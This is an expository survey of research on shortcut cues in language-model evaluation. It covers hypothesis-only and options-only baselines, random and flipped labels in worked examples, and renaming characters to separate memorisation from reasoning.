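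BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on this version and never scored above 53%. Confusion over the negated claims could in principle also produce a chance score, but most of those claims already occurred elsewhere in the dataset, so their wording was not new. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair conclusion about this model after this training, but the result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from more than 1,210 training examples, or from examples in which "not" gave no help.

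### When a partial-input test fails, and when it succeeds

A dataset can be solvable from surface cues even when a hypothesis-only model scores at chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this with a counterexample in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the two words together give the label. For example, A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Neither word predicts the label by itself, so a model that reads only one of the sentences can only guess. A model that reads both can score 100% by looking up the label for each of the nine pairs.

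Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a real dataset, SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. When they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%. With that word, the model could solve 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The right label is contradiction, because the boy in the full premise is smiling at the camera. The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment", and adding "camera" changed the prediction to "contradiction". SNLI's training data includes several captions in which a child smiles at a camera, paired with a hypothesis about a child crying. Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a human reader, which may be too strong,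 since people tend to smile for photographs. Still, a model given only one noun from the premise has not compared the two sentences, and the hypothesis-only test had not shown that a model could reach the right label this way.

Models trained on a dataset with a high hypothesis-only score may still use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with items that a simple model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or by counting words and short phrases in both sentences. They rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. One hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox through a green field, and in the edited premise the ox carries her through the Sahara. The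 correct label changes from contradiction to entailment, but any cue in the hypothesis still favours contradiction.

The researchers edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each possible change of label, and tested a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Another 300 items came from a related task, in which the system judges whether a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The model scored about 75% on these. The word-counting model scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the others. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the word-counting model, since the researchers chose some of the items because it got the originals right. But RoBERTa's own scores don't depend on the comparison, and a model that relied only on the hypothesis could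 not have reached them.

The 42% is a real exception, although it is based on only 50 items. One possible explanation is that neutral hypotheses tend to contain an invented detail, such as a purpose, and the model keeps treating such details as a sign of neutrality even after the premise confirms them.

Srikanth and Rudinger present their finding as a necessary but not sufficient condition for inference. HANS supports this caution, because a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap also has to use the premise, and it would change its answer when an edit changed the overlap.

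### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

Researchers can apply the same design to multiple-choice exams by hiding the question and showing only the options. The hypothesis-only classifiers needed thousands of training examples, but Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that general language models need only a handful in the prompt. They gave four open models the options from three benchmarks, and in 11 of 12 cases the models did significantly better than always picking the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answers, much as the annotators' habits did in SNLI.

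Contamination was an obvious possible explanation, so Balepur and colleagues tested for it by showing the question with uninformative options, for instance by leaving them blank or printing the right answer four times. A model could then do well only by remembering the correct letter, but the models hardly ever did better than always choosing the most common correct letter. This rules out exact recall of the letter but not looser kinds of memory.

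They also asked LLaMA-2 to guess the missing question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which the model chose the right option after guessing a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original. In those cases, the model had reconstructed the task from the options rather than skipped it.

Newer models write out their reasoning, which makes it easier to see them doing this. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting a model reason before answering improved its options-only score in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers also classified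 180 samples of written reasoning. Some relied on a superficial feature, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated options that were false in themselves or tried to work out the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model went on to pick the right answer, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong one.

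The researchers treat this written reasoning only as soft evidence, but in one case they checked it by changing an option. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine as the only thing not found in a kitchen. The engine was the correct answer to the hidden question, which asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

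Training a model to answer from the options alone can reveal cues that a simple prompt misses. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) returned to the older method and trained a small model on the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written the additional wrong answers for MMLU-Pro. With a simple prompt instead of the special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

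Their result for GoldenSwag is more awkward. Other researchers had made this subset of HellaSwag to reduce the problem, and models do score lower on it when merely prompted with the options. After training, however, the small model scored 93% on the cleaned subset, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen one way such cleaning can go wrong. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then indicates that the answer is *not* contradiction.

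Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this kind of repair on 11,990 official questions for candidate judges in Ukraine. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times from the options alone, with the options shuffled. It got 1,419 items right all eight times, compared with about 0.2 expected from guessing. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times, along with a few on which it had given too few usable answers. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same items and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, also from the options alone.

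Scores like these need a correction, because a model may simply prefer one letter. If $q_j$ is the share of a model's answers that fall on letter $j$, and $k_j$ is the share of items for which $j$ is right, then this preference alone would earn

$$h = \sum_j q_j k_j.$$

Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%. It answered A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the items, so its $h$ is 28.7% and its score is only 0.5 points higher. For GPT-5.6, $h$ is 25.0%, and its score is 26.5 points higher. Of the 18 models that were not used in the filtering, only four scored more than about three points above $h$.

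Those four models could have memorised the exam verbatim, as its questions had been public since July 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, which knowledge of the law wouldn't help them do. Gemini reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the material. But neither did better from the options alone on the items it could reproduce. The models more likely used legal knowledge. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are to carry out "minor" or "various" everyday transactions. Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code will recognise the first as its wording. Recognising it is a real ability, but a question about a legal problem is supposed to measure a different one.

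The form of the options also matters. On LEXam, another legal benchmark, models shown only the options scored at chance. Its options are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

None of this shows that models neglect the question when they can read it. On a sample of 400 of the filtered items, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the question, far more than the options alone could give it. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, therefore measured how much the options add when the question is present. Suppose a model gets a share $A_{FT}$ of the questions right in its own words. If it knows those answers and guesses the rest among $k$ options, its multiple-choice score should be $A_{FT} + (1 - A_{FT})/k$. Their measure of exploitation is whatever the actual score, $A_{MC}$, has beyond that:

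$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right).$$

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly in its own words should score 70% when given four options, because it can guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If it scores 80%, $E$ is 10 points. Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, Raman and colleagues found that large models tended to gain substantially when they could reason after seeing the options. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options if the models had to reason before seeing them. "Exploitation" may be too harsh a name for all of $E$, though, because options can also clarify what kind of answer is expected or help a model notice an arithmetic error.

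The answer options are themselves a surface cue when the aim is to find out whether a model can produce an answer. Some researchers keep the options but replace the right one with "none of the other answers". Chandak and colleagues propose removing them, so that the model answers in its own words and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the official one. They tried this on difficult competition maths problems, for which a program can reliably mark free answers. A small second model's marks agreed with the program's at 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple-choice results for the same problems agreed with the program's marks at only 0.26. In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result differed, the model had picked the right option but got the problem wrong when it had to write the answer itself.

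## Changing the label words in worked examples

Like the answer options of an exam, the worked examples used for in-context learning can contain helpful words. Each example ends in a label, such as "positive" or "negative", and a label can give away an answer by itself. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, asked models to sort sentences from party manifestos by topic. They found that several correct answers came from an overlap between the sentence and the label, such as the label "peace" for a sentence about "peaceful negotiations".

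Suppose a prompt contains four labelled film reviews, followed by a fifth, "Dull from start to finish", that the model has to label. Researchers have altered the labels in such prompts in three main ways.

| Review in the prompt | Ordinary labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a superb cast. | positive | positive | negative | bar |
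| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| The plot falls apart after ten minutes. | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| I could happily watch it again tonight. | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| *Fifth review, if the model follows the examples* | negative | no pattern to follow | positive | foo |
| *Fifth review, if the model goes by the label's usual meaning* | negative | negative | negative | a guess |

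Random labels destroy the pairing between reviews and labels but leave the words "positive" and "negative" in the prompt. A model that learns the task from the pairing should fall to chance accuracy, while a model that can already judge reviews only has to recognise the task from the prompt. Flipped labels keep the pairing consistent but contradict the usual meaning of the words. Using "foo" and "bar" as labels keeps the pairing but removes the meaning, so this version is strictly a cue-removal test.

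### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each prompt normally contained 16 examples, and the tasks came from 26 datasets, though the two largest models were tested on only six of them. The models generally did much better with correctly labelled examples than with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

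Min and colleagues went further and made every label wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept between 92% and 100% of the improvement that correct examples had given them. The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, whose classification score fell by nearly 10%.

Aside from how they paired texts with labels, the examples apparently helped by showing the models what kind of text they would be given and which answers were allowed. When the researchers replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings. When the model had to produce the label itself, scores were 5 to 16 points lower with random English words as labels than with labels chosen at random from the real ones.

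Min and colleagues concluded that correct labels "are in fact not required" for in-context learning to help. That fairly describes their scores, but the experiment could not establish the stronger claim that models are unable to learn a pairing of inputs and labels from a prompt. With two possible labels, random assignment leaves about half of them right, so the examples offer no consistent alternative to the pairing the model learned in training.

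### Flipped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in six tasks with two possible answers, giving the model 16 examples of each class. They still scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a score far below 50% means the model is following the reversed labels in the examples.

The smaller models' scores changed fairly little and often did not fall below 50%, even when every label in the prompt was flipped. No version of GPT-3 fell clearly below chance. But text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones.

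A simple calculation turns this fall into an estimate of how often the model followed the examples. Let $a$ be its accuracy with ordinary labels. Suppose that with flipped labels it reverses its usual answer with probability $w$, and otherwise answers as before. Its new score $s$ is then

$$s = a(1-w) + (1-a)w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{a-s}{2a-1}.$$

The first term covers items that the model would have got right and did not reverse. The second covers items that it would have got wrong, where reversing the answer happens to make it right. With $a = 0.903$ and $s = 0.225$,

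$$w = \frac{0.903 - 0.225}{0.806} \approx 0.84.$$

On this account, the model followed the flipped examples about 84% of the time. Even if it had followed them every time, it would have scored 9.7% rather than zero, because reversing its mistakes would have turned them into correct answers.

The calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that the model always gives one of them, and that it is equally likely to reverse its answers on easy and hard items. It also treats six tasks as one. A model with an ordinary accuracy of 90.3% on every task would average 23.1% if it followed the examples completely on five tasks and ignored them on the sixth. That is almost the observed score, but such a model would behave very differently from one that reverses 84% of its answers on every task.

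Scores in the middle of the scale are also ambiguous. A score of 50% gives $w = 0.5$, which could mean that the model follows the examples half the time or that the contradiction has left it guessing. Guessing can't explain the 22.5% score, because it would give a score of about 50%.

Training mattered as well as size. PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31% with flipped labels. Under the same assumptions, it therefore followed the examples at least 69% of the time, whatever its original accuracy. Flan-PaLM, a version with instruction tuning (extra training on tasks phrased as instructions), never fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the usual meaning of labels. It doesn't always prevent a model from flipping its answers, since text-davinci-002, which did so, belonged to OpenAI's line of instruction-following models.

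Another test replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests that the small models had relied on the meaning of the label words. On RTE, a natural language inference test, the largest of OpenAI's Codex models scored over 80% with the meaningless labels, while two smaller ones scored close to chance. Instruction tuning made models better at learning the new labels, although it had made them worse at following flipped ones. The smallest Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points.

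Some of the same researchers then trained models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols, a method they call *symbol tuning*. The training included no flipped labels, but *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that it restored much of the ability to follow them. Different training could therefore at least partly change the instruction-tuned models' tendency not to follow flipped labels.

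### What accuracy hides

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment and disagreed with the conclusion people had drawn from it. They measured the probability a model gave to the right label, as well as whether it ranked that label first. On a two-label task, that probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing accuracy, even though the model has become much less confident.

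The measure was the average logarithm of the probability of the right label. For the largest model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered this average by 0.51 on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. With natural logarithms, this means the probability of the right label fell to about 60% of its earlier value on a typical review. The model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

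Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues could have missed the harm from random labels. Min and colleagues measured only whether answers were right. They normally used 16 examples, and the harm grows as the prompt gets longer. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels hurt larger models more. Finally, some of their scores may have been close to chance even with correct labels, so random labels could not have lowered them much.

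In an experiment that is harder to dispute, Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models who wrote each one. Because the messages were private, the models could learn to tell the two writers apart only from the labelled examples in the prompt. All but one of the models did better than chance.

Kossen and colleagues' results with flipped labels are more mixed. Models, including some far smaller than GPT-3, learned to predict the flipped labels more often than not. But their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap did not close even when examples filled the whole prompt. Kossen and colleagues therefore reject both of Wei and colleagues' main claims, that small models ignore flipped labels and that large ones can override what they learned in training.

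The second disagreement is partly about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues count a model as overriding its earlier knowledge when most of its answers flip. Kossen and colleagues expect an ideal learner to become as confident in the new rule as it was in the old one. That standard is much higher, so a model that meets Wei and colleagues' standard can still fail it.

### How the results fit together

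All three sets of results make sense if a model combines what it already knows with what the examples show. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning, but allows that some labels may be wrong. Each correctly labelled review doubles these odds, and each flipped one halves them.

With 16 random labels, about eight are right and eight wrong. Their effects cancel out, so the odds stay near 1,000 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning, and the reader labels the next review in the ordinary way. This matches Min and colleagues' result, although the reader has paid attention to every label. If all the labels are flipped, the odds after eight are still about 4 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning. After 16 they are about 66 to 1 against it, and the reader switches to the flipped meaning.

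Whether a model follows flipped labels should depend on how many flipped examples it sees and how strong its earlier belief is. There is some evidence for this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

Real models are less consistent than this reader. When Kossen and colleagues put equal numbers of examples with ordinary and flipped labels in one prompt, models favoured whichever kind came last, even though the order should not have mattered.

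Models can also give a single bad example far too much weight. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that models can't do without examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. They corrupted one example and left the rest correct. After seven good examples and one bad one, the imaginary reader, starting with no preference, would favour the right rule by 64 to 1. Four models of up to 8 billion parameters lost 16 points on average across all settings. On the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B had used the rule from the bad example in 81% of the cases where the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one.

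That result is almost the opposite of Min and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A model can judge a film review without help, so it can ignore the labels, but it can only learn what an invented symbol means from the worked examples.

### A score that could only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested flipped labels again, on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition and concludes that such models cannot learn reversed labels from a few examples.

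The rate had to be zero because of how the formula defines it. The formula counts only answers that match both the true label and the inverted label, but the experiment changed every label to a different one, so no answer could match both. Even a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would have scored zero. The introduction describes the rate differently, as the share of predictions that are correct under the inverted labels, which would be a sensible measure.

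In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with eight ordinary examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Its answers matched the flipped label the other 52.6% of the time. Applying the calculation for $w$ to four of the models gives the following estimates for SST-2.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Estimated $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 0.65 |
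| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 0.11 |

The base version of Llama, without instruction tuning, followed the flipped examples more often than not. Its accuracy was still falling steeply, from 66.4% with four examples to 37.4% with eight, so stopping at eight was too early to draw a firm conclusion. The results for the two Llama models also fit Wei and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning makes it harder for models to follow flipped labels.

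Tasks with more than two labels need more care because a wrong answer is not always the flipped label. On SNLI, a three-label inference dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 53.9% of the time and the flipped label 23.8% of the time, less than guessing would produce. The flipped examples disrupted the model's answers, but it had not learned the new rule.

Each prompt began with an instruction saying that the model was a sentiment classifier and should classify the review as "POS" or "NEG". Krishna Kumar kept this instruction when he flipped the examples, so a model that went on labelling good reviews "POS" was following it. The low values of $w$ may also partly reflect whether a model followed the instruction or the flipped examples when the two conflicted.

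*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about even smaller models, of around 1 billion parameters. Contrary to Min and colleagues' result, accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels. Every model also improved with examples when the labels were consistently flipped in both the examples and the expected answers. But this improvement doesn't show that the models succeeded at the flipped task. Without examples, a model that can already do the ordinary task gives the ordinary labels and gets nearly every flipped item wrong, so its score could rise simply because the examples made its answers more random.

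### Newer tests

Experiments in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) confirm that label words strongly influence models' answers. Liu gave six base models eight short animal descriptions labelled "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", the models recognised a described dog at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Eight identical labels are also quite good evidence that the expected answer is always "cat", though Liu treats the result as a failure.

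In another version, the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples show a model which answers are allowed, and helps explain why random labels hurt performance so little when they are drawn from the allowed answers.

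Political scientists increasingly use language models to sort texts by the definitions in a codebook, a set of written rules for each category. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave each definition a different category's label, so that the text defining a rally might appear under "march". A model that follows the codebook should use the labels in their new senses.

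Models rarely gave the label that the new codebook required. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B gave the required label 10.8% of the time and the original label 55.8% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study, did somewhat better on a smaller sample, giving the required label 24.5% of the time and the original 57.0%. On party manifestos, which had 49 possible labels, it never gave the required one. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) also reports low scores for four open models that had to use reassigned labels.

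Examples had more effect than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues added examples that still carried the original labels, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.39 out of 1 against the new codebook on reports of political violence in Pakistan. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, the score rose to 0.79, close to the model's 0.81 with the original codebook. This is strong evidence that a fairly large recent model uses the pairing of texts and labels in its examples.

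This result is weaker evidence that the model had grasped the categories. For each text, the researchers had picked the most similar examples they could find. On two of the three datasets, a program that ignored the codebook and chose the most common label among those examples achieved 74% to 93% of the gain that Mistral-7B got from examples. A model could therefore follow the examples, even with changed labels, largely by copying the labels of the most similar texts.

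These studies tested open models, not the leading commercial systems. Llama-3.3-70B is much less capable than those systems, so its results are a poor guide to how often they would follow a reversed codebook.

### When ignoring the labels makes sense

When the labels in the worked examples were jumbled, Min and colleagues' models still labelled new film reviews by their content. This is a sensible response. A person given 16 reviews with jumbled labels and asked to label a seventeenth would probably assume that the labels had been mixed up by mistake. A model that can already judge sentiment does not need to learn it again from the prompt.

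The same behaviour is a shortcut if the benchmark is supposed to measure learning from examples, because a model can score well by recognising a familiar task, without using the pairings of inputs and labels. Tests with ordinary labels can't detect this, since the familiar rule and the demonstrated rule give the same answers.

Outside experiments, the two rules sometimes give different labels. Suppose a clinic wants messages labelled by test result, and one reads, "Wonderful news, the scan found nothing." The right label is "negative", but a model that goes by the cheerful tone will write "positive". A few correctly labelled examples should be enough to prevent this mistake. A model has even less reason to make it when given a codebook, in which the researcher has written down what each label means.

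Wei and colleagues describe following flipped labels as an ability that appears in large models. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirms across several model families that larger models are more easily swayed by flipped labels, but treats the labels as noise and the larger models as more vulnerable to it. Neither description is wrong, because a prompt that reverses the labels without explanation could contain a mistake or be intended to set a new rule.

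Telling the model about the reversal removes that ambiguity. When Kossen and colleagues did this, the instruction helped at first but made no difference once the prompt contained enough examples. The remaining uncertainty is therefore hard to explain as a reasonable suspicion that the labels are wrong.

Errors on reversed labels could still come from an auxiliary demand. Writing "negative" after a glowing review means suppressing a well-practised response, and people would make mistakes too. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) report something similar in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They tested Gemma-2 27B on whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" reversed. The model struggled badly to learn the task from examples alone. They suggest that models given examples were solving the puzzle itself but had not yet learned to reverse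 the answer.

Kossen and colleagues found that their models learned to label positive and negative reviews "A" and "B", which have no relevant meaning, faster than they learned to swap the labels "positive" and "negative". The models learned the letters about equally well whichever one stood for positive. Part of the difficulty with swapped labels therefore comes from the conflict between their old and new meanings, and a model that fails to learn the swap may still be able to learn other label pairings from a prompt.

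## Replacing the names in stories and factual questions

A character's name calls up knowledge that is not in the prompt. Anyone who has watched the American comedy *The Big Bang Theory* connects "Sheldon" with a particular physicist, his friends and many earlier scenes. In *Memorization Over Reasoning?*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) hypothesised that if models do well on questions about fictional characters because of memorised surface cues, removing the names should sharply reduce their accuracy. The final version of the study, *Beyond Math*, appeared in March 2026 and covers GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3.

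Jiang and Ferraro renamed the main characters in three ways:

- Placeholders, so that Sheldon and Amy become P0 and P1.
- Names from the same culture, such as Andrew and Sally.
- Names from another culture, such as Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

They left minor characters' names unchanged in every task to match the TV scenes, where they replaced only the main characters' names.

### Recognising the source

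Jiang and Ferraro tested whether the new names blocked the models' memory by asking the models which work a passage came from. They used 200 passages of about 312 words each, five from each of 40 TV series, films and novels.

| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Placeholders | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| Same culture | 56% | 52% | 58% |
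| Another culture | 40% | 24% | 32% |

Renaming made the works much harder to recognise, but with ordinary English replacements, all three models still identified the right work more than half the time. Names from another culture reduced recognition most for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, while placeholders were slightly more effective for Llama.

Jiang and Ferraro treat success on this check as a sign of verbatim memory, but someone who has never learned a line of the script can tell which show a scene comes from if it names Sheldon, Leonard and Penny. The 98% therefore shows that GPT-4o can match characters to works, and perhaps nothing more. A name-cloze test, in which researchers hide the only character name in a passage and ask the model to restore it, comes closer to testing verbatim memory. *OWL* (2025) applies this test to books and repeats it with the words of each passage shuffled, to see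 how much recall depends on word order.

### Six tasks with new names

The main experiment used six existing benchmarks and names from another culture. The table gives each model's score before and after renaming.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who is speaking in a TV scene | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find mentions of the culprit in the crime series *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
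| Summarise a TV episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Link the names and pronouns that refer to the same film character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Choose the personality trait shown in a passage from a novel | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| Answer questions about scenes from *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |

In their abstract, Jiang and Ferraro put the largest drop at 45.2%. That figure must refer to GPT-4o's guesses about speakers, but the scores in the table differ by 46.2 percentage points, or 59% of the original score. This drop is also far larger than those on the other five tasks, where no model lost more than 17.2 points.

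Half of the tasks are scored on accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly right. The culprit and pronoun tasks use F1, which penalises both missed mentions and false alarms, and the summaries use ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A summary with new names loses ROUGE points if the reference keeps the old ones.

Jiang and Ferraro suggest that tasks about actions depend on direct links between cues and answers, while tasks about motives encourage inference. A simpler explanation is that the tasks need different amounts of information from outside the passage. The answer to a question about *Friends* is a phrase in the dialogue, so a model can find it whatever the characters are called. Scores on that task fell by less than six points.

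### What guessing the speaker requires

Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) introduced the speaker task in *TVShowGuess*. They hid the main speakers' names in scenes from five series and intended systems to draw on all the earlier scenes too. They found that the answer depended on earlier events in 46% of the cases they examined from *Friends* and 68% of those from *The Big Bang Theory*.

In one scene from *Friends*, Rachel, who is breastfeeding, worries about drinking coffee, and someone replies that he went through this with Ben and Carol. Viewers know that Ben is Ross's son and Carol is his former wife, so the speaker must be Ross. If Ross is renamed Meilin, that knowledge no longer matches any of the candidate names, and a model can find the answer only by ruling out the other speakers. Renaming removes information that the task was designed to require, so in such cases the test is partly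 a partial-input test.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about the series solves every case that the scene itself settles and guesses the rest. Random guessing scores 31.6% on *Friends* and 37.8% on *The Big Bang Theory*, so this reader would score

$$0.536 + 0.464 \times 0.316 \approx 68\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.325 + 0.675 \times 0.378 \approx 58\%.$$

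Being unable to use what they knew about the series could therefore explain a sizeable drop in the models' scores, but not a drop to about 32%, which is no better than the 36.6% that random guessing scores across all five series. The renamed scenes still contained usable clues, such as one speaker addressing another by the new name. Either the models made almost no use of these clues, or the new names caused a further difficulty.

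The names may have misled the models about gender. Jiang and Ferraro say they kept each character's gender, but their published list for the TV task renames Monica "Bojing" and Joey "Cuixia", and an appendix labels the same list "with gender swap". In their sample character descriptions, GPT-4 calls Bojing "he" and Cuixia "she". A model that correctly works out that a woman is speaking might therefore choose the wrong name.

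*CineSubBench* (2026), a benchmark based on film subtitles, warns that a new name can change gender cues, cultural associations, word frequency and the way a model splits the name into tokens, all at once. Renaming central characters lowered all five models' average scores for writing about a film's story, but the drop was clearly different from zero only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Jiang and Ferraro tried to replace some of the lost knowledge by adding short descriptions of the characters, which made little difference. But the descriptions contain general traits, such as Chandler being "witty and self-deprecating", and include nothing about Ben or Carol.

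They also gave 100 multiple-choice questions to three graduate students, first with the original names and then with new ones. The two who did not know the series scored 46.2% and 60.7% with the original names, and 47.1% and 58.0% with the new ones. The third, who knew the series, scored 86.6% and then 84.4%. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that renaming leaves the clues needed for reasoning intact. The order of the two rounds weakens this conclusion, because the students could have remembered their earlier answers and the original names.

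The gap between the students is more informative. With the original names, the student who knew *Friends* scored 26 and 40 points more than the others. One person is weak evidence, but the result agrees with Sang and colleagues' analysis that people also need to know the series. If renaming stops a model from recognising *Friends*, a fair comparison is with a person who has never watched it, and a lower score does not show that the model understands dialogue badly.

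### Telling a model not to remember

Jiang and Ferraro also kept the original names and changed the instructions. They first told the models to analyse relationships, events and personality traits, match them to known characters, and not recall from memory who had said the lines. Accuracy on the speaker task fell by about 10%, which for GPT-4o meant a drop from 78% to about 70%. When they instead told the models to recall the names exactly and not to infer anything, scores stayed close to the originals. Jiang and Ferraro take this as evidence that the models rely on memorisation by default.

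Models that ignored the instruction to recall would also have scored about the same. There is no evidence that a model can turn off recall on request. The other prompt may have lowered scores by pushing the models into a less effective method. In two paraphrased versions, Jiang and Ferraro asked for only the final option, so the models could not write out the analysis they were supposed to do. The prompt also told them to match the speakers to "known characters", so even a model that followed it would have needed its memory of the series.

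### Newer tests of stories

Renaming matters less when a model is given the relevant text. *STAGE* (2026) contains 151 full-length film scripts, each in an original and a renamed version, with names changed consistently across the scripts, questions and reference answers. In *August: Osage County*, for example, Barbara becomes Clara Ford. The models tested include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

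On questions that connect several scenes, removing the script lowered scores by 41.7 to 51.6 points, while renaming changed them only slightly, and those changes could have been due to chance. The models may still have recognised the films from their plots, so the stable scores after renaming do not rule out recall. But the large drop without the script suggests that the models could not have scored well from memory of the films alone.

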